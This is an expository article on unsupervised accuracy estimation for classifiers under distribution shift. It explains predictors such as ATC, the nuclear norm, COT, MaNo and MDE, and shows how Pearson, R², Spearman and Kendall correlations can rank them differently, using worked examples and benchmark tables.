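# Judging Performance Predictors by the Correlation of Their Scores with Out-of-Distribution Accuracy

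## What performance predictors output and how they are tested

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for an image of tissue. Developers normally report its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on labelled examples from the same collection as the training data. That figure can be misleading when the inputs come from somewhere else. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a practitioner who wants to use an X-ray classifier on data from a new hospital. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) mentions self-driving cars that enter new cities in changing weather. Unlabelled inputs are easy to collect in such settings, but labelling them takes money and expert time.

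A performance predictor helps someone decide whether to trust a classifier on new data, or which of several classifiers to use. It takes a trained model and an unlabeled test set, and returns a number that indicates how well the model will do on that set. This task is also called unsupervised accuracy estimation or automated model evaluation.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it runs on. In-distribution accuracy is a model's accuracy on data that resemble its training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on shifted data. Most work in the field uses the same classes in training and testing, so every test input belongs to a class the model was trained to recognize.

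A synthetic corruption is a shift made by computer. The standard example is ImageNet-C, which is built from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. It has 95 test sets, one for each combination of 19 kinds of damage, such as blur or altered contrast, and five levels of severity.

A natural shift arises during data collection. For example, Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, which may stain their slides in different colours, as Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*.

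A subpopulation shift changes how common certain groups are. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ten predictors on 29 test sets, includes classifiers trained on the face collection CelebA to recognise blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training images are women. The test set consists of 180 blond men, the group on which such classifiers tend to do worst. Some authors use the term more broadly. Lu and colleagues, for example, also apply it to a "dog" class with golden retrievers in the training photographs and huskies in the test photographs.

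Synthetic corruptions are convenient for research because they leave labels valid. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so one labelled test set can be turned into dozens more with little extra work. Guillory and colleagues pointed out early on that these corruptions do not come from any real process of data collection, so a method that handles them may be of little use under natural shift.

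### Accuracy estimates and surrogate scores

Some predictors output an accuracy estimate, such as 71%. Anyone who later obtains labels can compare it with the true accuracy and measure the error in percentage points. Recent methods of this kind output more than a single accuracy figure. MOVAL (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, 2026) also estimates other performance measures, such as the F1 score, which suits data in which one class is rare. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) aims to provide an interval around the estimate that contains the true performance with a chosen probability.

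Other predictors output a surrogate score, a number that should rise or fall with accuracy but does not estimate it, so a score of 0.4 does not mean 40% correct. In *MANO*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) aim for a score that correlates linearly with the true OOD accuracy. According to Yu and colleagues, more papers propose surrogate scores than direct estimates. Because the difference between a surrogate score and an accuracy has no meaning, researchers judge the score by how closely it correlates with accuracy across many models or test sets.

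Converting a score into an accuracy estimate requires labelled data. In *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024) compute the score and the true accuracy on a series of synthetic test sets, fit a straight line through the points, and use the line to estimate accuracy from the new, unlabelled set's score. The estimate depends on the assumption that a line fitted to blurred and noisy images also holds for, say, images from another hospital's scanner.

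### How the common predictors work

Most of the predictors start from a classifier's raw outputs. For input $i$, a classifier with $k$ classes computes $k$ numbers $z_{i1},\dots,z_{ik}$, called logits. The softmax function turns them into positive values that sum to one:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}e^{z_{il}}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest value, and that value is its confidence in the prediction. The rows for all $n$ test inputs form the $n \times k$ prediction matrix $P$.

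**Average confidence** is the mean of the largest values:

$$\mathrm{AC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j p_{ij}$$

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right at every confidence level, so that predictions with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The average confidence of a calibrated model equals its accuracy. Neural networks are often overconfident, especially under distribution shift, so their average confidence tends to overestimate their accuracy.

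**Difference of confidences (DoC)** corrects for overconfidence that was already present on familiar data. Guillory and colleagues measure how far average confidence falls between labelled in-distribution data and the new data, and subtract that fall from the known in-distribution accuracy:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ID}}-(\mathrm{AC}_{\text{ID}}-\mathrm{AC}_{\text{new}})$$

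They also use the difference as an input to a regression of the kind described above.

**Average thresholded confidence (ATC)** counts instead of averaging. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a threshold $t$ on labelled in-distribution validation data so that the share of inputs with confidence above $t$ equals the accuracy there. The estimate for the new data is the share of inputs above the same threshold:

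$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i:\max_j p_{ij}>t\}$$

A second version replaces the largest probability with the negative entropy of the whole row, which is high when the probability is concentrated in a few classes.

A toy case with ten validation images and ten new ones, each set in order of confidence, shows the steps.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
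| Validation: confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Validation: correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| New data: confidence | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The model gets eight of the ten validation images right, so eight confidences must lie above the threshold. Any threshold between 0.66 and 0.74 achieves this, and we use 0.70. One wrong prediction (0.81) lies above it and one right prediction (0.66) lies below, which is acceptable because only the totals have to match. On the new data, five confidences exceed 0.70, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%.

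The same table yields the two earlier estimates. Average confidence on the new data is 0.718, which gives an estimate of about 72%. Average confidence on the validation data is 0.835, so confidence has fallen by 0.117, and DoC gives 0.80 − 0.117, or about 68%. The three estimates use the same ten numbers but differ by up to 22 percentage points, and without labels for the new images we cannot tell which is closest. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work in every case without assumptions about the shift.

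All three methods look at one input at a time and ignore which classes the model predicts. The **nuclear norm** takes this into account. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, observed that a classifier in trouble often piles its predictions into a few classes, so they wanted a score that is high only when predictions are both confident and well spread. The nuclear norm $\lVert P\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix, which measure how much the matrix extends in each of its independent directions. Dividing by the largest possible value makes test sets of different sizes comparable:

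$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}}$$

Suppose a two-class model gives its chosen class a probability of almost 1 for each of four images. The score is 1 if the model assigns two images to each class, but drops to 0.71 if it assigns all four to the first class, because only one singular value is left. Average confidence is 1 in both cases.

**Confidence optimal transport (COT)** deals with the same problem by way of the class frequencies. Lu and colleagues define the estimated error as a transport distance, the least total cost of turning the model's probability rows into a set of definite labels whose class shares match those of the in-distribution data. The cost of giving image $i$ the label $y$ works out as $1-p_{iy}$. In effect, the method finds the cheapest assignment $a$ of labels to images that respects those shares:

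$$\hat{\varepsilon}=\min_a\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-p_{i,a(i)}\right)$$

Without the restriction on shares, every image would take its top class and the result would be one minus average confidence. The restriction can only add cost, so COT's error estimate is never lower than the one from average confidence. If the four images above all go to the first class while the known data are split evenly between the two classes, two images have to change label at a cost of 1 each, and the estimated error is 50%. COT assumes that class shares stay roughly the same under the shift. A variant, COTT, applies a threshold to the individual costs, as ATC does to its scores.

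**MaNo**, short for matrix norm, goes back to confidence alone. Xie and colleagues normalise the logits of each image into a row $q_{i1},\dots,q_{ik}$ that sums to one, and then compute

$$\left(\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}q_{ij}^{4}\right)^{1/4}$$

The fourth power gives most of the weight to large entries. For the four images, the score is 0.84 whether or not the predictions spread over both classes. The normalisation is new. The exponential in the softmax can magnify errors in the logits, so when the outputs over the whole test set are uncertain, the method replaces $e^{z}$ with the first terms of its series, $1+z+z^2/2$. It does this when the average of $-\log p_{ij}$ over all entries of the matrix is 5 or below, and otherwise uses the ordinary softmax. In the paper's experiments, natural shifts fell at or below 5 and synthetic and subpopulation shifts fell above it, so a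 comparison across both groups can mix scores from two formulas.

**Meta-distribution energy (MDE)** uses the size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Peng and colleagues assign each input an energy, where $T$ is a positive constant:

$$Z_i=-T\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{z_{ij}/T}$$

Large logits mean low energy. They then pass the energies of the whole test set through a softmax and average the negative logarithms:

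$$\mathrm{MDE}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}e^{Z_m}}=\log\sum_{m=1}^{n}e^{Z_m}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Z_i$$

The right-hand form, a rearrangement, shows two properties of MDE. Adding the same amount to every energy leaves MDE unchanged, so the score depends on how unequal the energies are and not on their average, although the authors motivate the method with a rise in average energy as corruption worsens. The score also contains a term $\log n$, which does not affect comparisons between corrupted copies of one test set, since they all have the same size, but a set of 10,000 images scores about 1.6 higher than a set of 2,000 with the same spread of energies.

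**Agreement** needs a second model. It is the share of inputs on which models $h$ and $h'$ make the same prediction:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(h,h')=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i:h(x_i)=h'(x_i)\}$$

The simplest use of disagreement is to estimate a network's error by how often two networks, trained in the same way from different random starts, disagree. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that the disagreement rate equals the error on average if the ensemble of such networks is calibrated class by class. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when someone would want the estimate, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels. Baek and colleagues avoid the calibration requirement by comparing agreement on old and new data across many pairs of models.

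Except for agreement, these predictors all draw their evidence from the outputs of the model being tested. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the field's common weakness, because shift distorts those outputs too. It adds a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence.

### The grid of models and test sets

To test a predictor, a researcher needs many pairs of score and true accuracy. These pairs can be arranged in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each test set. Each cell below gives the score and then the true accuracy, using invented values.

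| | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Test set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 / 90% | 0.60 / 70% | 0.40 / 50% |
| Model B | 0.85 / 80% | 0.65 / 60% | 0.45 / 40% |
| Model C | 0.90 / 70% | 0.70 / 50% | 0.50 / 30% |

Only the evaluator uses the labels of these test sets, to compute the accuracy in each cell. The predictor gets the unlabelled inputs and, for methods such as ATC and DoC, labelled in-distribution data. A hospital that applies the predictor to its own unlabelled images adds a column with scores but no accuracies.

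The fixed-model design correlates scores with accuracies along a row, which tests whether the score can monitor one model. In the example, a lower score always goes with a lower accuracy for each model, so an engineer who runs model C would be right to worry when the score falls from 0.90 to 0.50. Deng and colleagues used this design in their 2023 work on the nuclear norm, running each classifier on 95 corrupted test sets and computing a separate correlation for each classifier.

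Correlating down a column tests whether users can choose between models by their scores. The same nine pairs now give the opposite result. On every test set, the score ranks the models in exactly the wrong order, and a user who trusted it would pick model C, which is 20 percentage points less accurate than model A. Having weaker models that are more overconfident is enough to produce this pattern. Yu and colleagues use this fixed-test-set design with pools that mix architectures, including a pool of 109 models for the test sets derived from ImageNet.

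The correlation over all nine cells is 0.76 (Pearson's coefficient, on which 1 is a perfect straight line). This is fairly high, but it doesn't describe how well the score works for either use. It is positive because accuracy in the example varies by 40 points between test sets and by only 20 between models, so the good correlations within rows outweigh the bad ones within columns. With milder shifts and a more varied pool of models, the correlation for the same score could be near zero or negative.

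In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) call the two directions dataset-centric and model-centric evaluation and report them separately for the same set of predictors. Many other papers report only one, and readers need to know which cells of the grid were used to compute a published correlation before they can interpret it.

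## What each correlation statistic measures

Suppose a researcher has $n$ pairs of score and true accuracy, $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$, from one row or one column of the grid. Papers in this field summarise such pairs with five statistics: Pearson's $r$, $R^2$, Spearman's $\rho$, Kendall's $\tau$ and a weighted version of $\tau$. These measure different things, so on the same pairs one can be close to 1 while another is zero or negative.

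### Closeness to a straight line

Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. With bars for averages,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\;\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the models' scores and accuracies follow a straight line. It ranges from −1, when all points lie on a falling line, to 1, when they all lie on a rising one. A model adds to the numerator when its score and accuracy are both above average or both below, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other below. The amount is the score's distance from the average score times the accuracy's distance from the average accuracy, so a model far from the others counts for much more than a typical one.

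$R^2$, the coefficient of determination, starts from a fitted line. The method of least squares chooses a slope $w$ and an intercept $b$ so that the estimates $\hat a_i=ws_i+b$ have the smallest possible total squared error. Then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

The denominator is the squared error from guessing the average accuracy every time, without using the scores. An $R^2$ of 0.9 means that the line removes 90% of that error. For a straight line fitted to one score, $R^2$ equals $r$ squared, so it does not distinguish a rising line from a falling one. The two are equal only on the pairs used to fit the line. If a researcher applies an old line to new pairs, $R^2$ can be negative, which means that the line does worse than guessing the average accuracy of the new pairs.

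### Agreement between rankings

Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks instead of the numbers themselves. If no two models tie, it reduces to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \left(R(s_i)-R(a_i)\right)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $R(\cdot)$ is a model's rank by score or by accuracy. Yu and colleagues give this formula for their benchmark. Ties are likely on small test sets. With the 180 photographs in the CelebA test set, accuracy can only move in steps of about 0.56 percentage points, so two of 30 models can easily have the same accuracy. Tied models then share the average of their ranks, and the researcher has to compute $r$ on the ranks because the short formula is no longer exact.

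Kendall's $\tau$ looks at two models at a time. The score and the accuracy either agree on which of the two is better or disagree. If $C$ pairs of models agree and $D$ disagree,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Without ties, choosing the model with the higher score gives the better one in a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs, so a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.6 corresponds to 80%. Spearman's $\rho$ has no such simple interpretation, because it squares the difference between each model's rank by score and its rank by accuracy. On the same data, $\tau$ is usually closer to zero than $\rho$, so a $\tau$ from one paper can't be compared with a $\rho$ from another.

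Both statistics treat a mix-up between the two worst models as seriously as one between the two best. The weighted $\tau$ gives each pair a weight:

$$\tau_w=\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if score and accuracy rank models $i$ and $j$ in the same order, and −1 if in opposite orders. A common weight is $w_{ij}=1/R_i+1/R_j$, where $R_i$ is the rank of model $i$ and the top model has rank 1. Misordering the first and second models then has a weight of 1.5, compared with 0.21 for the ninth and tenth. The ranks can come from the accuracies or the scores, and some software averages the two results.

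When Deng and colleagues (2025) rank models, they report both $\rho$ and the weighted $\tau_w$, which they say suits a user who wants the best model. The nuclear norm's average over three natural shifts is 0.86 by $\rho$ and 0.75 by $\tau_w$. For the same purpose, Yu and colleagues suggest checking how many of the models that a score places in the top tenth belong there.

### One outlier among five models

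The following invented pool shows how far the statistics can part. The last column gives the estimates from the least-squares line, $\hat a=0.87s+0.13$.

| Model | Accuracy | Score | Rank by accuracy | Rank by score | Line's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 | 4 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 2 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 3 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 4 | 1 | 0.79 |
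| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 5 | 5 | 0.31 |

The average accuracy is 0.676 and the average score 0.624. The products of the deviations add up to 0.1973, and the squared deviations to 0.1787 for accuracy and 0.2267 for the score. This gives

$$r=\frac{0.1973}{\sqrt{0.1787\times 0.2267}}\approx 0.98,\qquad R^2\approx 0.96$$

Model 5 alone supplies 0.1594 of the 0.1973 in the numerator, or 81%.

For $\rho$, the rank differences are 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0. Their squares add up to 20, and

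$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 20}{5\times 24}=0$$

Of the ten pairs of models, the four that include model 5 agree and the other six disagree, so $\tau=(4-6)/10=-0.2$. In the weighted version, the agreeing pairs have a total weight of 2.88 and the disagreeing pairs 6.25, so $\tau_w=-0.37$.

The score ranks the four good models in exactly reverse order, so someone who trusted it would choose model 4, the worst of them. The $R^2$ of 0.96 reflects the fact that the score correctly separates model 5, which is far worse than the rest. That is useful for catching a broken model, but not for choosing among working ones.

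Without the outlier, the remaining four points lie exactly on a falling line, so removing it raises $R^2$ to 1 and lowers $r$, $\rho$ and $\tau$ to −1.

Ranks limit the influence of a single outlier, because even a terrible model is only one place below the next worst. They help much less when the pool contains a group of weak models. For example, if a score perfectly separates 15 good models from 15 poor ones but orders the models within each group exactly backwards, $\rho$ is 0.50, which many readers would call a moderate success. Kendall's $\tau$ is only 0.03, because the 225 correctly ordered pairs across the groups barely outnumber the 210 incorrectly ordered pairs within them.

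A scatter plot can show why a correlation is low. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and plotted their in-distribution accuracy, a simple predictor that needs no labels from the new data, against their OOD accuracy for 172 pairs of datasets. Some plots showed a clear rising line. Others showed one of three patterns that could each produce a low correlation. In a vertical stack, the models had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy but different OOD accuracies, so in-distribution accuracy couldn't separate them. In a flat line, every model failed on the new data, so there was hardly any difference in OOD accuracy to predict. In a shapeless cloud, both accuracies varied without any visible relation.

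### Changes of scale

Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, its relationship to other quantities often curves near the top of the range. A common way to straighten the curve is probit scaling, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. On this scale, the step from 90% to 99% is about the same size as the step from 50% to 85%.

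Deng and colleagues apply the transformation to accuracies and scores to get a better linear fit. It works only for quantities between 0 and 1. Meta-distribution energy (MDE), for example, can't be transformed directly, because its smallest possible value on a set of 10,000 images is $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2.

$\rho$, $\tau$ and $\tau_w$ keep their values under any strictly increasing change of scale, while $r$ and $R^2$ keep theirs only under linear ones, such as a switch from fractions to percentages. For example, if five models have accuracies of 50%, 70%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and a score equals the probit of the accuracy, $R^2$ is 0.91 on the ordinary scale and exactly 1 after probit scaling of the accuracies. Both $\rho$ and $\tau$ are 1 in either case, since the order of the models does not change.

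This makes it hard to compare values of $R^2$ from different papers. One common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C, which consists of 95 corrupted versions of its test set. For the nuclear norm and a VGG-11 network, Deng and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.995 on CIFAR-10-C, while Peng and colleagues report 0.910. Rescaling and differences in how the two groups trained their networks may each explain part of the gap.

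A line fitted on the probit scale also predicts a probit, which the user has to convert to an accuracy with $\Phi$. The same probit error corresponds to different errors in accuracy at different points on the scale. An error of 0.1 is about 4 percentage points near 50% accuracy, but only about 0.3 points near 99%.

### When to prefer ρ and when R²

Yu and colleagues use $\rho$ as their main statistic and illustrate the choice with three plots from their benchmark. Two come from OfficeHome, which has pictures of 65 classes in four styles, and one comes from PACS, which has seven classes in four styles. The dispersion score in the third row measures how far apart the predicted classes are in a network's internal features.

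| Score | Test images | $R^2$ | $\rho$ | Pattern in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaNo | OfficeHome, real photographs | 0.912 | 0.475 | A few outliers with accuracy below 0.4 |
| MDE | PACS, art | 0.881 | −0.911 | A nearly straight falling line |
| Dispersion score | OfficeHome, product images | 0.475 | 0.793 | A rising trend that is not straight |

They prefer $\rho$ because outliers easily distort $R^2$ and because $R^2$ misses relations that are always increasing but nonlinear. They also argue that a ranking is usually enough in practice, since a user often just wants the best model or the test set on which a model does best.

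As in the five-model example, a few very weak models give MaNo a high $R^2$ although it orders the pool only moderately well. The dispersion score has the opposite problem. Its $R^2$ is low, but a user could still choose models with it fairly successfully. The MDE case is less clear. $R^2$ correctly shows that the points lie close to a line, but whether a $\rho$ of −0.911 is a failure depends on whether MDE is supposed to rise or fall as accuracy increases.

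$R^2$ becomes more useful when someone wants to turn the score into an accuracy. Peng and colleagues do this with a straight line, so they need the points to lie close to one. For the pairs used in the fit, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the line is

$$\text{error}=\sigma_a\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the accuracies. In the five-model example, $\sigma_a$ is 18.9 percentage points and the typical error 3.8. With an $R^2$ of 0.475, as for the dispersion score, a line would still leave errors 72% as large as those from guessing the average, even though the ranking is decent. A fitted curve might do better there, so the low value counts against the straight line as much as against the score. The formula also shows that $R^2$ alone does not determine the error. The same $R^2$ of 0.96 would mean a typical error of only 1 point if the accuracies had a standard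 deviation of 5.

The choice of correlation statistic can determine which method ranks first in a comparison. Peng and colleagues tested the nuclear norm and MDE on collections of corrupted images, using three networks for each collection.

| Corrupted images | Nuclear norm: $\rho$ | MDE: $\rho$ | Nuclear norm: $R^2$ | MDE: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.973 |
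| CIFAR-100-C | 0.993 | 0.988 | 0.950 | 0.966 |

The nuclear norm has a slightly higher $\rho$ on both collections, but MDE has a higher $R^2$ on both, and by a wider margin. $R^2$ is more relevant for a method that ends in a linear regression.

Another of their experiments shows how much either statistic can fail to capture. They varied the constant $T$ in the energy formula for a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10, and recorded both the correlations on corrupted images and the mean absolute error (MAE) of the accuracy estimates on natural shifts.

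| $T$ | $\rho$ | $R^2$ | MAE in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.929 | 3.32 |
| 10 | 0.982 | 0.918 | 9.50 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.923 | 10.26 |

Between $T=1$ and $T=10$, $\rho$ barely changes and $R^2$ drops by 0.056, while the error grows more than fivefold. Between $T=10$ and $T=100$, the error and $R^2$ both rise slightly. $R^2$ is a better warning sign than $\rho$, but both are computed only on the corrupted test sets, while the errors occur on natural shifts. So a low $R^2$ is good evidence that a linear conversion will be inaccurate, but a high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that the conversion will be accurate on other shifts.

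### The direction of a score

Some scores, such as average confidence, should rise with accuracy. Others, such as confidence optimal transport (COT), estimate the error and should fall as accuracy rises. The direction does not affect $R^2$, but $\rho$ and $\tau$ change sign if a researcher enters a score with the wrong sign, which makes a good predictor look very bad.

Deng and colleagues list the expected direction of all 12 scores they test. Ten should rise with accuracy. The other two, COT and the class transport distance, are distances and should fall. The class transport distance measures how far the mix of predicted classes is from an even one. For these two scores they report $-\rho$ and $-\tau_w$, so a higher value is always better and a negative value in their tables indicates a real failure. Class entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many classes, should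 rise with accuracy. But its $\rho$ is −0.55 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because they fooled an earlier model.

This list includes average energy among the scores that should rise with accuracy, although the paper associates high energy with low confidence.

If the software computes the weighted $\tau$ by averaging the results from both rankings, negating the score beforehand gives a different value from negating the result afterwards, because a negated score puts different models at the top. In the five-model example, negating the score gives 0.11 and negating the result gives 0.37.

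The sign matters most for MDE. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, its $\rho$ is negative on 23 of 29 test sets, including −0.83 on CIFAR-10-C and −0.89 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. Peng and colleagues, who proposed MDE, report values of $\rho$ above 0.98 on images. Whether the negative values count as a failure depends on whether Peng and colleagues intended MDE to rise or fall as accuracy rises.

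Their paper gives conflicting answers:

- The results tables show positive correlations for MDE. They also show positive correlations for average energy, although it rises in the paper's first figure as accuracy falls. The tables therefore seem to give the size of each correlation without its sign.
- The theoretical part links MDE to the negative log-likelihood, a loss that is high when a model assigns little probability to the true class. On this account, MDE should fall as accuracy rises.
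- An appendix describes a positive linear correlation between MDE and accuracy when the authors look at one class at a time.
- The formula printed for accuracy counts wrong predictions instead of right ones, which is probably a slip.

The method works whether the correlation is positive or negative, because the regression can fit a negative slope. This may be why the paper never specifies the direction.

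Yu and colleagues treat a higher MDE as a prediction of higher accuracy. They must have reversed the sign of COT, since its $\rho$ on CIFAR-10-C is 0.98. If MDE's sign should also be reversed, most of its negative correlations are successes. The average $\rho$ of all ten predictors on CIFAR-10-C would then rise from 0.75 to 0.91. MDE would pass the benchmark's threshold for an effective predictor, a $\rho$ above 0.7, on five test sets instead of none. Its average $\rho$ over the 29 test sets would rise from −0.34 to 0.34, about the same as MaNo's.

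Another possible explanation is that MDE rises with accuracy when one network is tested on many test sets, as in the experiments by Peng and colleagues, and falls with accuracy when many networks are tested on the same test set, as in the benchmark. The grid of models A, B and C showed that a score can behave this way. The published correlations do not establish which explanation is right, but under either one, the negative values are not evidence that MDE carries no information about accuracy.

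Reversing the sign wouldn't fix every result. MDE would then correlate negatively with accuracy on the six test sets where its $\rho$ is now positive, with values of −0.54 on the chest X-rays of CheXpert and −0.50 on the online comments of CivilComments. A user without labels can't know which test sets are the exceptions, so the researcher has to fix one direction in advance. Ignoring the signs would raise the average size of MDE's correlation from 0.34 to 0.44, but only by assuming that users know the right direction for each test set.

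The direction of COT's score is not in doubt, because the score is an estimate of error. On Waterbirds, which tests bird recognition against unusual backgrounds, its $\rho$ is −0.96, meaning that COT ranked the models almost exactly backwards. The same value with a positive sign would be one of the best results in the benchmark.

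## One model across many test sets

The fixed-model design correlates scores with accuracies along one row of the grid. It resembles the situation of a hospital that already uses a classifier and wants to know whether the classifier still works after its scanner or patients change. A study of several models calculates the correlation separately for each model and may average the results, but it never compares one model's score with another's.

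### From distances to prediction scores

An early study of this kind came from Deng and Zheng, in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2021). They expected a classifier to do worse on data that lie further from its training data. To measure how far, they used the classifier's features, the numbers that its second-to-last layer computes for each image. If the features have mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ on the training data, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ on the test set, the Fréchet distance is

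$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_0-\mu\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_0+\Sigma-2(\Sigma_0\Sigma)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows when the average features move, and the second when their spread or their correlations change. Neither term requires labels.

Few real collections share the same classes, so Deng and Zheng made their own test sets. They started from one labelled set, replaced the background of every image with a patch from an unrelated photograph, and applied three of six transformations, such as rotation or a brightness change. They repeated this with different choices to make more than a thousand labelled sets for each of two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs in 12 classes. Spearman's $\rho$ between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both classifiers.

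They then fitted a straight line to the synthetic sets and used it to estimate accuracy on five real ones. These are the results for the three sets of photographs:

| Test set | True accuracy | Estimate from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 93.4% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| Pascal | 86.1% | 83.9% |

The estimates reverse the true ranking of the three sets. Caltech's photographs have plain backgrounds and prominent objects, which makes them easy to classify but very different from the cluttered training photographs. In the synthetic sets, difficulty had increased with distance, but this relationship did not hold for Caltech. A small neural network that received the feature statistics as well as the distance reduced the error on Caltech from 13.6 to 4.0 percentage points. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that their method assumes the synthetic transformations can approximate real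 variation.

Deng and colleagues (2023) kept the design but replaced the distance with scores computed from the model's predictions. They tested 12 networks on corrupted images, with six trained on ImageNet, three on CIFAR-10 and three on CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). The best score, the nuclear norm, had an average $R^2$ of 0.979 on ImageNet, 0.990 on CIFAR-10 and 0.989 on CUB-200. The runner-up, average thresholded confidence (ATC), had 0.924, 0.920 and 0.727.

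### Results for each model

Deng and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 12 scores and added two kinds of test. One uses CLIP models, which classify an image by matching it to written descriptions and need no training on ImageNet's labels. The other uses ImageNet-3D, which has six kinds of corruption at five severities and accounts for scene depth, so that fog, for example, is thicker over distant objects. The table gives $R^2$ for five of the scores, calculated separately for the model in each row.

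| Test sets | Model | Average confidence | ATC | Average energy | COT | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-20 | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| | RepVGG-A0 | 0.817 | 0.836 | 0.753 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
| | VGG-11 | 0.932 | 0.939 | 0.956 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| CUB-200-C | ResNet-50 | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.780 | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| | ResNet-101 | 0.533 | 0.461 | 0.797 | 0.948 | 0.987 |
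| | PMG | 0.923 | 0.970 | 0.812 | 0.944 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT | 0.970 | 0.977 | 0.670 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| | DenseNet | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| | ConvNeXt | 0.543 | 0.409 | 0.269 | 0.957 | 0.967 |
| | CLIP-ViT-B | 0.930 | 0.958 | 0.883 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| | CLIP-ConvNeXt | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.758 | 0.973 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet-3D | ViT | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.081 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
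| | DenseNet | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.807 | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| | ConvNeXt | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
| | CLIP-ViT-B | 0.941 | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.963 | 0.976 |
| | CLIP-ConvNeXt | 0.914 | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.962 | 0.970 |

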